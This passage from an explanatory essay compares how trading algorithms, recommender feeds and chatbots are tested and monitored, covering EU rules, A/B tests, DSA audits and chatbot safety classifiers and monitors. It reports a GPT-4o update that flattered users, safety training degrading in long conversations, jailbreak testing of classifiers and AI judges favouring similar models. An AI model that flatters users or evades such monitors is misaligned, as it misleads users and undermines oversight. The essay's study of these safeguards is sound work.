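A test result applies to the version that the firm tested. A firm can usually say when it changed conventional software, but a model that learns can change its behaviour without anyone editing the code.

RTS 6 requires new tests before a firm deploys a substantial update. ESMA defines a material change or substantial update as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and it lists the retraining of machine learning components among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. A firm that retrains a model every night would therefore have to test it every night, or show that most of these updates make no material difference.

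ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when an update changes the typical order size by 10% or more, and each weekly update raises it by 2%. No single update requires a test, but after a year the algorithm is sending orders 2.8 times as large as the tested version did. The firm could avoid this by comparing each update with the last version it tested rather than with last week's. The total change would then pass 10% in the fifth week and trigger a test.

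Order size is easy to measure, but a learning system can also change in ways that a single number can't measure. It might start reacting to a news feed it used to ignore, or trading well on calm days and badly on volatile ones. A firm can run the updated model on a fixed set of test cases to look for changes in its behavior, but it will find only those that the test cases reveal.

Fixed limits are more useful here than tests, because a price collar or a position limit works the same way whatever the algorithm has learned. Firms can weaken this advantage by letting the limits adapt too. ESMA considers it good practice for firms, where feasible, to measure the market impact of their own orders during the day and update their controls accordingly. Such updates could tighten a limit when an algorithm starts to move the price. But a collar that widens automatically in volatile markets could also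 widen when the firm's own algorithm is causing the volatility. An outer limit that only a person can change would guard against this.

### Harm within the limits

A limit can only catch what someone has expressed as a threshold. Spoofing, for example, can involve orders of ordinary size at ordinary prices. The orders are manipulative because the trader intends to cancel them, which limits on price or size cannot detect. RTS 6 therefore deals with manipulation separately, requiring firms to have automated surveillance for suspicious patterns but allowing the alerts to arrive on the following trading day. Even in trading, where the case for fixed limits is strongest, the rules rely on checks after the fact for conduct that is hard to define.

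The crash of 2010 exposed a different gap in testing, because much of the harm came from interactions between firms that were each following their own rules. A firm can test its algorithm on historical prices, but the other firms in that data can't react to what the algorithm does. It can also simulate a market with other traders, but it has to guess how their algorithms behave, since competitors won't share them. SEC (2020), a staff report on algorithmic trading, says that such trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. An algorithm could therefore pass a test in normal conditions and still be dangerous in a crisis.

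Exchanges are better placed to handle interactions, because they see every order in their own market and can stop everyone at once. But they don't automatically see what is happening in other markets. On 6 May the futures market was already recovering while hundreds of shares were still collapsing. Investigators later needed about three months to assemble comparable data from the equity markets, according to Berman.

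Firms also have to set limits without knowing what the next crisis will look like. A position limit that is too loose allows a ruinous loss, while one that is too tight stops the firm from buying when other firms most need a buyer. A limit that suits the firm may still be bad for the market, which is a good reason for regulators to take an interest in the limits firms set for themselves.

### What carries over to feeds and chatbots

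Several trading controls would work for recommenders and chatbots with little change. A feed could stop autoplay after an hour, or show a teenager no more than three dieting videos a day, which would allow about 90 a month instead of several hundred. To enforce the cap on dieting videos, a model or person would only have to label each video's topic correctly.

An operator of a chatbot that can act on a user's behalf can block whole categories of action, such as deleting files or paying a new recipient, and can limit spending. A spending limit of $200 a week would have kept Anthropic's office vending machine from losing over $1,000 quickly, though it wouldn't have identified live fish as an odd thing to stock. Operators can enforce such limits in the payment software, outside the model, so that they hold even if someone talks the model into ignoring its instructions.

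The testing duties also apply to chatbots. An operator can release a new version to 1% of users first, as trading firms start with small trades, and test the system again after each retraining. It can also keep the previous version ready in case something goes wrong. Switching a chatbot off altogether needs more care, because it might cut off someone in distress mid-conversation.

These limits control how much a system does, how fast and with what powers. Much of the harm from a chatbot comes from what it says, and harmful advice has no equivalent of a price collar. A collar on a share works because the price is a number that can be compared with another number from the market, and a large gap between the two nearly always means trouble, whoever is trading. A sentence has no such reference point. "Take two more tablets" may be correct advice for one person and dangerous for another, and the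 difference may depend on something the user mentioned 40 messages earlier or never mentioned.

Banned words are a poor substitute. A chatbot that blocks every reply containing "overdose" will refuse to help a parent whose child has swallowed pills. It may also let through a warm reply that encourages someone to stop eating but uses no word on the list.

A chatbot's operator could have another model score each reply for danger and block any that scores above 0.9. The operator can fix that threshold in advance, but the score itself may be wrong. When a price collar rejects an order at €500, the firm can argue about whether 3% was the right margin, but it knows the order's price. The chatbot's operator has to defend the accuracy of the scores as well as the choice of threshold.

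## The case for measuring outcomes in live use

A cap on dieting videos limits how many a teenager sees, but it can't show whether her feed as a whole does her good or harm. Somebody has to measure what happens to users to find that out. Supporters of measuring outcomes think that when a system makes billions of small decisions, validation should focus on their combined effect, because a single decision rarely matters much.

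Recommender systems are well suited to measuring outcomes in live use because their operators can randomly vary what users see, record the responses within seconds, and undo a bad change the same day. The hard part is choosing what to measure and whom to compare.

### Replaying logged data

Before an operator shows a new ranking system to anyone, it can estimate how that system would have done on past traffic. Engineers call this off-policy evaluation, and a standard method for it is inverse-propensity weighting:

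1. The old system chooses items partly at random, and the operator logs each choice, its probability and the user's response.
2. For each logged choice, the operator works out how likely the new system would have been to show the same item.
3. It divides the new probability by the old one to get a weight.
4. It multiplies each response by its weight and takes the average over all visits.

In symbols, for n logged visits:

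estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [ p_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the information the system had about the user at visit i, aᵢ is the item it showed, and rᵢ is the user's response, for example 1 if the user said the video was worth watching and 0 if not.

Suppose the old system showed a cookery video with probability 0.1 and the new one would show it with probability 0.3. The weight is 3, because each showing in the log stands for three under the new system. If the only alternative is a football video, 1,000 visits might look like this:

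| Video | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Times shown | Users who said it was worth watching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cookery | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 100 | 60 |
| Football | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 900 | 360 |

The old system pleased 420 of 1,000 users, or 42%. The weighted total is 3 × 60 + 0.78 × 360, or about 460, so the operator can expect the new system to please about 46%.

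The estimate is right on average if the logged probabilities are correct and the old system had some chance of showing everything the new one might. A video that the old system never showed leaves no data to reweight. A video it showed with probability 0.001 would get a weight of 300 in the same example, so a single response could swing the estimate. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

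Feeds also show videos in sequence. If the new system is three times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 successive choices, the weight for the whole sequence is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Replay is therefore useful for rejecting bad rankings with little effort, but it provides little evidence of how a month on the new feed would affect anyone.

### Randomised tests and holdouts

An operator needs live users to measure how a new feed affects them. In an A/B test, the operator assigns some users at random to the new feed and leaves the others on the old one. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance can explain, the new feed is the likely cause.

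The operator picks a main metric, such as viewing time, and several guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount even if the main metric improves. A video service might use complaints, clicks on "not interested", and late-night viewing by teenagers as guardrails.

Operators can easily misread a guardrail by assuming that a rise is within the limit because it isn't statistically significant. Suppose the limit on late-night viewing is a rise of 1%, and the test of a new feed finds a rise of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.8% to a rise of 1.6%. This rise isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a rise well above the limit. The team needs more users or a longer test before it can rule that out.

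Users also affect each other. If people on the new feed share angrier posts, their friends on the old feed see those posts too, and the measured difference shrinks.

Operators also make many changes a year and may test each one for only a couple of weeks. If 40 changes each raise late-night viewing by 0.2%, no single test is likely to detect the increase, but together they raise it by more than 8%. An operator can detect this with a long-term holdout, which keeps perhaps 1% of users on last year's version and compares them with everyone else after twelve months. Those users miss a year of improvements, but they should still get safety fixes, such as a change that stops the system recommending videos about self-harm, even if this makes the comparison less clean.

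### YouTube's violative view rate

Experiments compare one feed with another, but an operator also needs to measure prevalence, or how much bad material its current feed shows. YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules, not counting spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers, and combines their decisions into a quarterly estimate.

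When YouTube (2021) first published the rate, it reported 0.16 to 0.18% for late 2020, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. Three years earlier the rate had been 0.63 to 0.72%, according to the NZ Herald.

Sampling views is a good choice because a video that a million people watched is far more likely to enter the sample than one that ten watched. It also finds violations that the filters missed. YouTube said at the time that automated systems detected 94% of violating content, but that figure can only cover violations that somebody eventually found.

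The rate has weaknesses too. A low rate can still mean many views, and YouTube wouldn't say how many times people had watched the offending videos. At five billion views a day (an invented figure), 0.17% would be 8.5 million. The rate also depends on YouTube's rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025, although viewers may have been watching the same things as before.

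The consultancy Analysis Group reviewed the sampling in a report Google requested. The review is useful, but a sound sample can't correct for what the metric's definition leaves out. The fifteen-year-old in the earlier example adds nothing to the violative view rate if every dieting video she watches complies with YouTube's rules.

### Test accounts and donated data

Outside researchers can check a feed without the company's help. They might register 20 test accounts as 13-year-olds and program half to linger on dieting videos while the other half scroll past them. After a week, they compare how many dieting videos each half received. Because the accounts differed only in this behaviour, the comparison shows how strongly the feed responds to lingering. It doesn't show how many real teenagers behave that way, or how the videos affect them.

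Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues favour this kind of audit in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), though they note that small choices about account settings or session length can change the conclusion. They also give a good reason not to rely on a platform's own explanations of its feed. In an earlier study, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", even though those accounts had never commented on anything.

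Donated data come from real users, who typically install a browser extension that records what they see. Researchers can then study real feeds and ask the volunteers what they think of those feeds, but volunteers may not resemble other users.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used donated data to study Twitter, now X, in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

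Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually spread, so these differences are small to moderate. Users liked the feed's tweets very slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18).

In Twitter's own A/B tests, the ranking had made people spend more time on the platform. A team that judged the feed by time spent would have called it a success, even though users said they wanted different political tweets.

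### When the metric improves and users don't

A platform could instead ask users what they want to see and rank by that. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from each user's roughly 20 tweets, the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The share of political tweets that attacked that side stayed about the same. Surveys need safeguards as well, because people may honestly prefer a feed that flatters their own side. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better than the simulation did.

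Surveys also produce few answers, since most people won't rate every video. Engagement data are free and plentiful, which is a major reason platforms use them to rank videos. Chatbot operators are tempted to rely on such data too, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had done well in A/B tests but made the model flatter users.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, altered people's feeds and measured how their attitudes changed. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed a ten-day study with a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension left every feed unchanged for three days, then altered only the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, such as support for political violence,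 and flagged any post with at least four. One experiment moved flagged posts down the feed, and a parallel one inserted more of them.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. By the study's estimate, each shift equals about three years of change in American polarisation. The true effects could be much smaller, because both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees in the first experiment).

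Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. An operator whose guardrails all measured engagement could therefore have made its users more hostile to each other without noticing. A platform could also plausibly reduce hostility without losing much business, but the experiment was too small to settle this. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the control group, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

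### Slow effects and switches that don't reverse

The best-known feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch the algorithm on, some had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

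Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, much as in the Meta study, but switching it on did. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who moved to the algorithm said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching it on also moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and increased engagement.

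The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after a chronological feed replaced it. That feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the algorithm still influenced what users saw.

An operator that creates a holdout by switching a feature off for existing users could find no effect even though the feature had already changed them. A holdout of new users who have never had the feature would be a better test, although it takes longer to build.

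The result is limited because only 24% of participants had been on the chronological feed, so the comparison that found an effect involved about 1,200 people. They had also chosen that feed themselves and may have been more or less easily influenced by the algorithm than other users. The experiment found no effect on hostility between parties in either direction, whereas Piccardi and colleagues did find one. Both results can be true because Piccardi and colleagues targeted the most hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds.

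Seven weeks may also be too short. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities could take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. A seven-week test would also miss an eating disorder that develops over a year.

### People the average hides

Averages can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a new feed raises satisfaction by 0.01 points on a ten-point scale for 99.9% of users and lowers it by 2 points for the other 0.1%. The average still goes up, so the feed would pass a test based on average satisfaction, even though it would make 100,000 people much worse off on a service with 100 million users.

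The usual remedy is to analyse subgroups separately, which works if the operator knows which group to examine and can identify its members. A test on 1% of those users would include about 1,000 of the people harmed, enough to detect a drop of 2 points. But if those people are recovering from eating disorders, the platform could find them only by collecting or inferring health data, which EU law restricts. Even age is unreliable, because any analysis that uses stated age counts a twelve-year-old who claims to be 21 as an adult. Solarova and colleagues found that Meta's auditors relied on stated age to judge whether the company knew who was a minor.

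Operators can avoid part of this problem by measuring extreme exposure, for example by counting the users for whom more than half of a week's videos concerned dieting or self-harm. This requires labeling videos but not diagnosing anyone, and the count would include the fifteen-year-old whom the violative view rate misses.

### The Digital Services Act

All these methods let the platform decide what to measure and publish. In 2026, Meta moved its enforcement reports to a half-yearly schedule, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Platforms also have reasons to withhold bad results. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a case in which most US states accused it of designing addictive features and concealing internal research on their harms, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The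 case shows why outsiders might not trust a platform's choice of figures, although the settlement doesn't establish that the accusation was true.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes some of this choice away from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its rules for them amount to a system of validation in which nobody has to review individual recommendations:

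- Each year, the company assesses the systemic risks of its service, including those from its recommender, and takes measures to reduce them (Articles 34 and 35). Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, health, elections and fundamental rights.
- At least once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the company meets its duties (Article 37).
- Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request internal data to study systemic risks, and researchers can also get access to public data (Article 40).
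- The European Commission can investigate and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The DSA doesn't prescribe which metrics to use. In the first round of audits, published in 2024, auditors often used benchmarks the platforms had defined, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out.

### What auditors checked

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports figures from the audit firm KPMG, which is itself a DSA auditor. Compact says 19 of 23 services received negative opinions in the second round of audits, published in late 2025. But only 6% of all opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. According to KPMG, the most common failing was in the duty to send people prompt notices of decisions and tell them how to seek redress, which has little to do with feeds. Auditors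 gave a negative opinion on that duty in 43% of the reports.

Auditors examined recommenders less deeply. Solarova and colleagues read the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to see how auditors had checked compliance with the rule that users must be able to change how a feed ranks content. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after they changed the settings and concluded that the settings influenced the recommendations, but didn't say how much. Meta's auditors checked that the option existed and was easy to find, in nearly identical reports for Facebook and Instagram. TikTok's auditors admitted they couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period, because the recommender kept changing.

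TikTok received the worse conclusion, apparently because its auditors were more open about what they couldn't establish. This gives auditors an incentive to be less open. Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests.

The audits were even weaker on systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) found that first-round auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risks and linked them to some measure. They gave no opinion on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating those services.

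X was the exception. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions despite an open investigation, partly because X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender affected systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and replaced it with BDO, which withheld its opinion the next year. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and rotation can protect independence, but in this case the change removed the criticism.

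The platforms' own assessments have a similar gap. The advocacy groups Liberties and EPD found no baseline metrics, amplification rates or counterfactual analysis in the second round, and called recommenders the least assessable part of systemic risk. Counterfactual analysis estimates what would have happened under a different feed, typically using A/B tests and holdouts. Large platforms run such tests routinely, so they could probably have included some results.

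The 2026 Digital Services Act risk reports cover more than earlier ones. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's guidelines, and that Google has added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But they caution that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

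### What the Commission found

The Commission has been more willing than the auditors to judge recommender systems. Its main findings in 2025 concerned transparency, data access and tools for reporting illegal content, but in 2026 it turned to the feeds.

In February, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks of infinite scrolling, autoplay and its recommender. It also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss to have much effect, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. The Commission made a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

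The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, dated 6 November, concerns cumulative harm. It describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission objects to the endless repetition of such videos.

These findings are all preliminary, the companies can contest them, and they have been slow to arrive. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach its first finding about the feed's design, a period in which a platform can change its recommender hundreds of times. By November 2026 it had made five preliminary findings against the company, without far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

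On 3 December, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's first four annual assessments had all identified the risk, but it had stayed largely unchanged, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Identifying a risk every year doesn't reduce it unless somebody also sets a target and checks whether the company has met it.

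The EU may still improve the system. The Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA on 4 December and aims to finish it by November 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports.

### What outside access can add

The DSA's data access rules best address the complaint that platforms choose their own metrics. With internal data, researchers could count cases of extreme exposure, or compare several platforms using one definition of harmful content. The detailed rules for vetted researchers only took effect in October 2025, so few results can have come from them yet.

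Platforms have resisted even the simpler duty to share public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. That December, it fined X €120 million for several transparency breaches, including one over researchers' access.

Logs alone can't replace an experiment, because they only record what users did on the feed they had. The Meta study of 2020 needed the company's cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without such help because X let users choose between two feeds, and Piccardi and colleagues could do so because a browser extension can reorder a web page. Neither method works as easily in a phone app with a single feed, which is how most people use TikTok. For such apps, regulators could require platforms to run certain experiments and give outsiders the results.

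### Trading and chatbots

Trading firms have excellent outcome data, since every trade has a price and eventually a profit or loss. They can use it to compare two versions of an algorithm over a month. But the data comes too late to protect against a sudden fault, because a firm that waits for the day's results may already have lost its capital.

Chatbots are closer to feeds, and EU law now treats at least one that way. According to Erkul Dayanc's *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the extra duties apply from the end of December. OpenAI will have to assess every year the risks to users' mental and physical well-being.

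A chatbot's operator can run A/B tests and keep holdouts just as a video service does, but it has less to count. It has no equivalent of views on banned videos, and Sharma and colleagues' study suggests that users' ratings make a poor guardrail metric. To measure how common harmful conversations are, the operator needs something that can read a very large number of conversations and judge each one as a whole.

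## The case for automated checks on every exchange

Software can read a chatbot's conversations as fast as the chatbot produces them. Supporters of automated checks therefore want a monitor to score every exchange, while people set its rules, study its results and handle the few cases it escalates.

The case for checking every exchange automatically is stronger for chatbots than for trading algorithms or recommenders. A recommender's operator can label a video once and reuse the label for every viewer. A trading firm can't wait for a language model to judge each order. If the model took a tenth of a second, that would be over 3,000 times as long as the order's round trip to the exchange. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and the few seconds that takes are long enough for another model to check it.

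Suppose a user has talked to a chatbot about dieting every evening for three weeks, and tonight she asks how long a person can go without food. A novelist or someone planning a religious fast could ask the same question. The user's message might pass through half a dozen checks, most of which OpenAI or Anthropic has described using.

### Before the reply

An input classifier scores the message before the chatbot answers. It can block a plainly dangerous request, and if it runs while the chatbot prepares its first words, the user may not notice any delay. It can do little about the question about food, because the question is harmless for most people who ask it. When harm is rare, most flags are false. If 1,000 users ask the question in a day and 20 of them have an eating disorder (invented figures), blocking it would turn away 980 people to protect 20.

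The operator could instead send the question to a more careful model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a router that chooses between fast chat models and slower reasoning models during a conversation. The company planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, because reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. It was doing so by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

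A mistaken switch does less harm than a mistaken refusal because the user still gets an answer, though she may wait longer for it. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* reports that adults who preferred the older GPT-4o still objected, saying OpenAI was treating them like children. In a statement quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that routing happens message by message and that each switch is temporary. This makes the switch less intrusive, but it could also end the protection early. If the user's next message asks for a soup recipe, a router that gave too much weight to the latest message would return her to the ordinary model.

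### While the chatbot is writing

An output classifier scores the reply as it streams onto the screen and can stop it partway. The question about food is easier for it to handle, because it can let through a reply about the dangers of fasting and stop one that encourages her to fast. However, she will already have read whatever appeared before then.

The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on artificial examples generated from written rules. They look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a system that judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it:

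1. A probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) as the chatbot produces it. The probe is a simple formula that takes numbers the chatbot has already computed, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up.
2. The system averages the recent scores, so that one odd word can't stop a reply.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier, itself a small language model, scores the exchange as well.
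4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the chatbot has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

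In training, the average covers 16 tokens. A score above zero means harm is more likely than not. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −1, the average is −0.44 and the reply continues. If all sixteen score 2, the average is 2, which is much stronger evidence of harm even though no token scores as high as 8.

Training such a probe is hard because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one may go on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score that shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each point in the reply by e^z, where z is the averaged score at that point. A point that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe learns mainly from the passages where it detects harm. The weighting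 also heavily penalises confident false alarms, which matters because a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

### What the classifiers cost

Cunningham and colleagues compared their final system with three earlier designs, including their own version of the original system. They measured refusals on real traffic and paid testers to try to get around each system.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | Queries refused in real traffic | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
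| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. If the last generation in the table cost about the same, the final system adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different models, but cost is no longer a strong objection to this kind of check. The saving comes from the probe, which passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive classifier.

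The drop in false refusals is much smaller when measured against the previous generation than against the original system. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but that older figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. They measured the previous generation at 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. At ChatGPT's volume, even a 0.05% rate would mean 1.25 million refused messages a day.

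Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts. This is encouraging, though a rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain.

The main limit of this evidence is that it concerns detailed weapons instructions, which are unusual in ordinary conversation and so probably easier to separate from harmless text. A classifier for emotional dependence would have to distinguish a kind reply from one that keeps a lonely user talking all night. It might need similar computing power, but its rate of false refusals could be much higher.

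### After the conversation

A batch monitor can score a logged conversation minutes or hours after it happens. This doesn't delay the reply, so the operator can use a larger model and give it the whole conversation. The score comes too late to change what the user has read, but the operator can still respond by offering the user help, restricting an account or correcting the chatbot.

Having a model read every conversation is affordable. If 10 million conversations a day average 5,000 tokens each, and the model costs 10 cents per million tokens (all invented figures), the monitoring costs $5,000 a day, far less than human readers would.

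Checking a whole exchange live takes more computation than checking it once at the end, because a live monitor must produce a new verdict after every message. A conversation of 100 messages with 100 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens, but a monitor that starts again from the beginning each time processes 505,000. Operators can avoid most of this repeated work by storing the results of earlier computation, which is how Cunningham and colleagues made their whole-exchange classifier practical.

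A batch monitor finds only the kinds of harm it is set to look for. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to discover the others (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude summarises a large number of conversations, and the system groups similar ones and analyses the groups. Clio aims to filter out private details long before a person looks at the results, as Willison explains. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) says that the scale and variety of use make comprehensive safety monitoring very difficult, and compares the tool to Google Trends.

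Clio could reveal, for example, that many users ask a chatbot to praise them for skipping meals, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about praise. It can also expose mistakes in other monitors. According to the software company ZenML, an initial analysis of a million conversations helped Anthropic find harmful conversations that its safety systems had missed and harmless ones they had flagged.

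Clio's results arrive after the conversations and describe groups, so Clio doesn't protect the user whose conversation it analyses. A few dozen harmful conversations among millions may never form a group of their own. When Claude summarises its own conversations, it may also leave out problems it missed the first time.

In the last layer, people read the flagged conversations. They can consider context that no classifier had, but only if the monitors flag few enough conversations for them to read. A reviewer must also decide what to do about a real danger, as in the Canadian case where an operator didn't tell the police about an account it had flagged.

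### Harm that builds up

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) responded to reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company admitted that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", as quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

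A separate classifier that scores one message at a time doesn't weaken over a long conversation as the chatbot does, because it scores the two-hundredth message the same way as the first. But scoring messages separately also prevents it from detecting harm that builds up across them.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and a certain kind of message is 1.2 times as likely to appear in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. One such message raises the chance that the conversation is harmful to 1.2 in 10,000, which is too low to trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold. Sixty of them multiply the odds by 1.2⁶⁰, or about 56,000, and raise the chance to about 85%. The true figure would be lower, because successive messages often repeat the same evidence. Still, a monitor that combined the messages could catch harmful conversations that a monitor scoring each message separately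 would miss.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can combine evidence like this if its developers have trained it to, but it still can't connect one evening's conversation with the next. OpenAI has tried to solve this with safety summaries, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model writes short notes about signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when relevant. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it might not help the user who is dieting.

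OpenAI tested these changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. Within long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, which makes the results hard to judge. An improvement of 50% could mean safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave four times as many unsafe responses as the second.

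The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. A mistaken note about suicide could change how the chatbot treats someone in later conversations.

### Who checks the monitor

Operators usually test a monitor by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave AI judges pairs of replies and counted how often the judges chose the reply marked as better in the reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% on a general set, but only 71% on a set about safety, where guessing would get 50%. Three Gemini models averaged 87% and 65%.

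These results don't measure how well a monitor would identify a harmful conversation, since choosing the better of two replies is a different task. Some of the apparent errors may also be due to incorrect labels. If experts disagree as often as OpenAI's clinicians did, an operator will struggle to show that a monitor is much more accurate than the experts are.

AI judges can also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers to several thousand difficult questions, without showing them the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the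 researchers allowed for accuracy.

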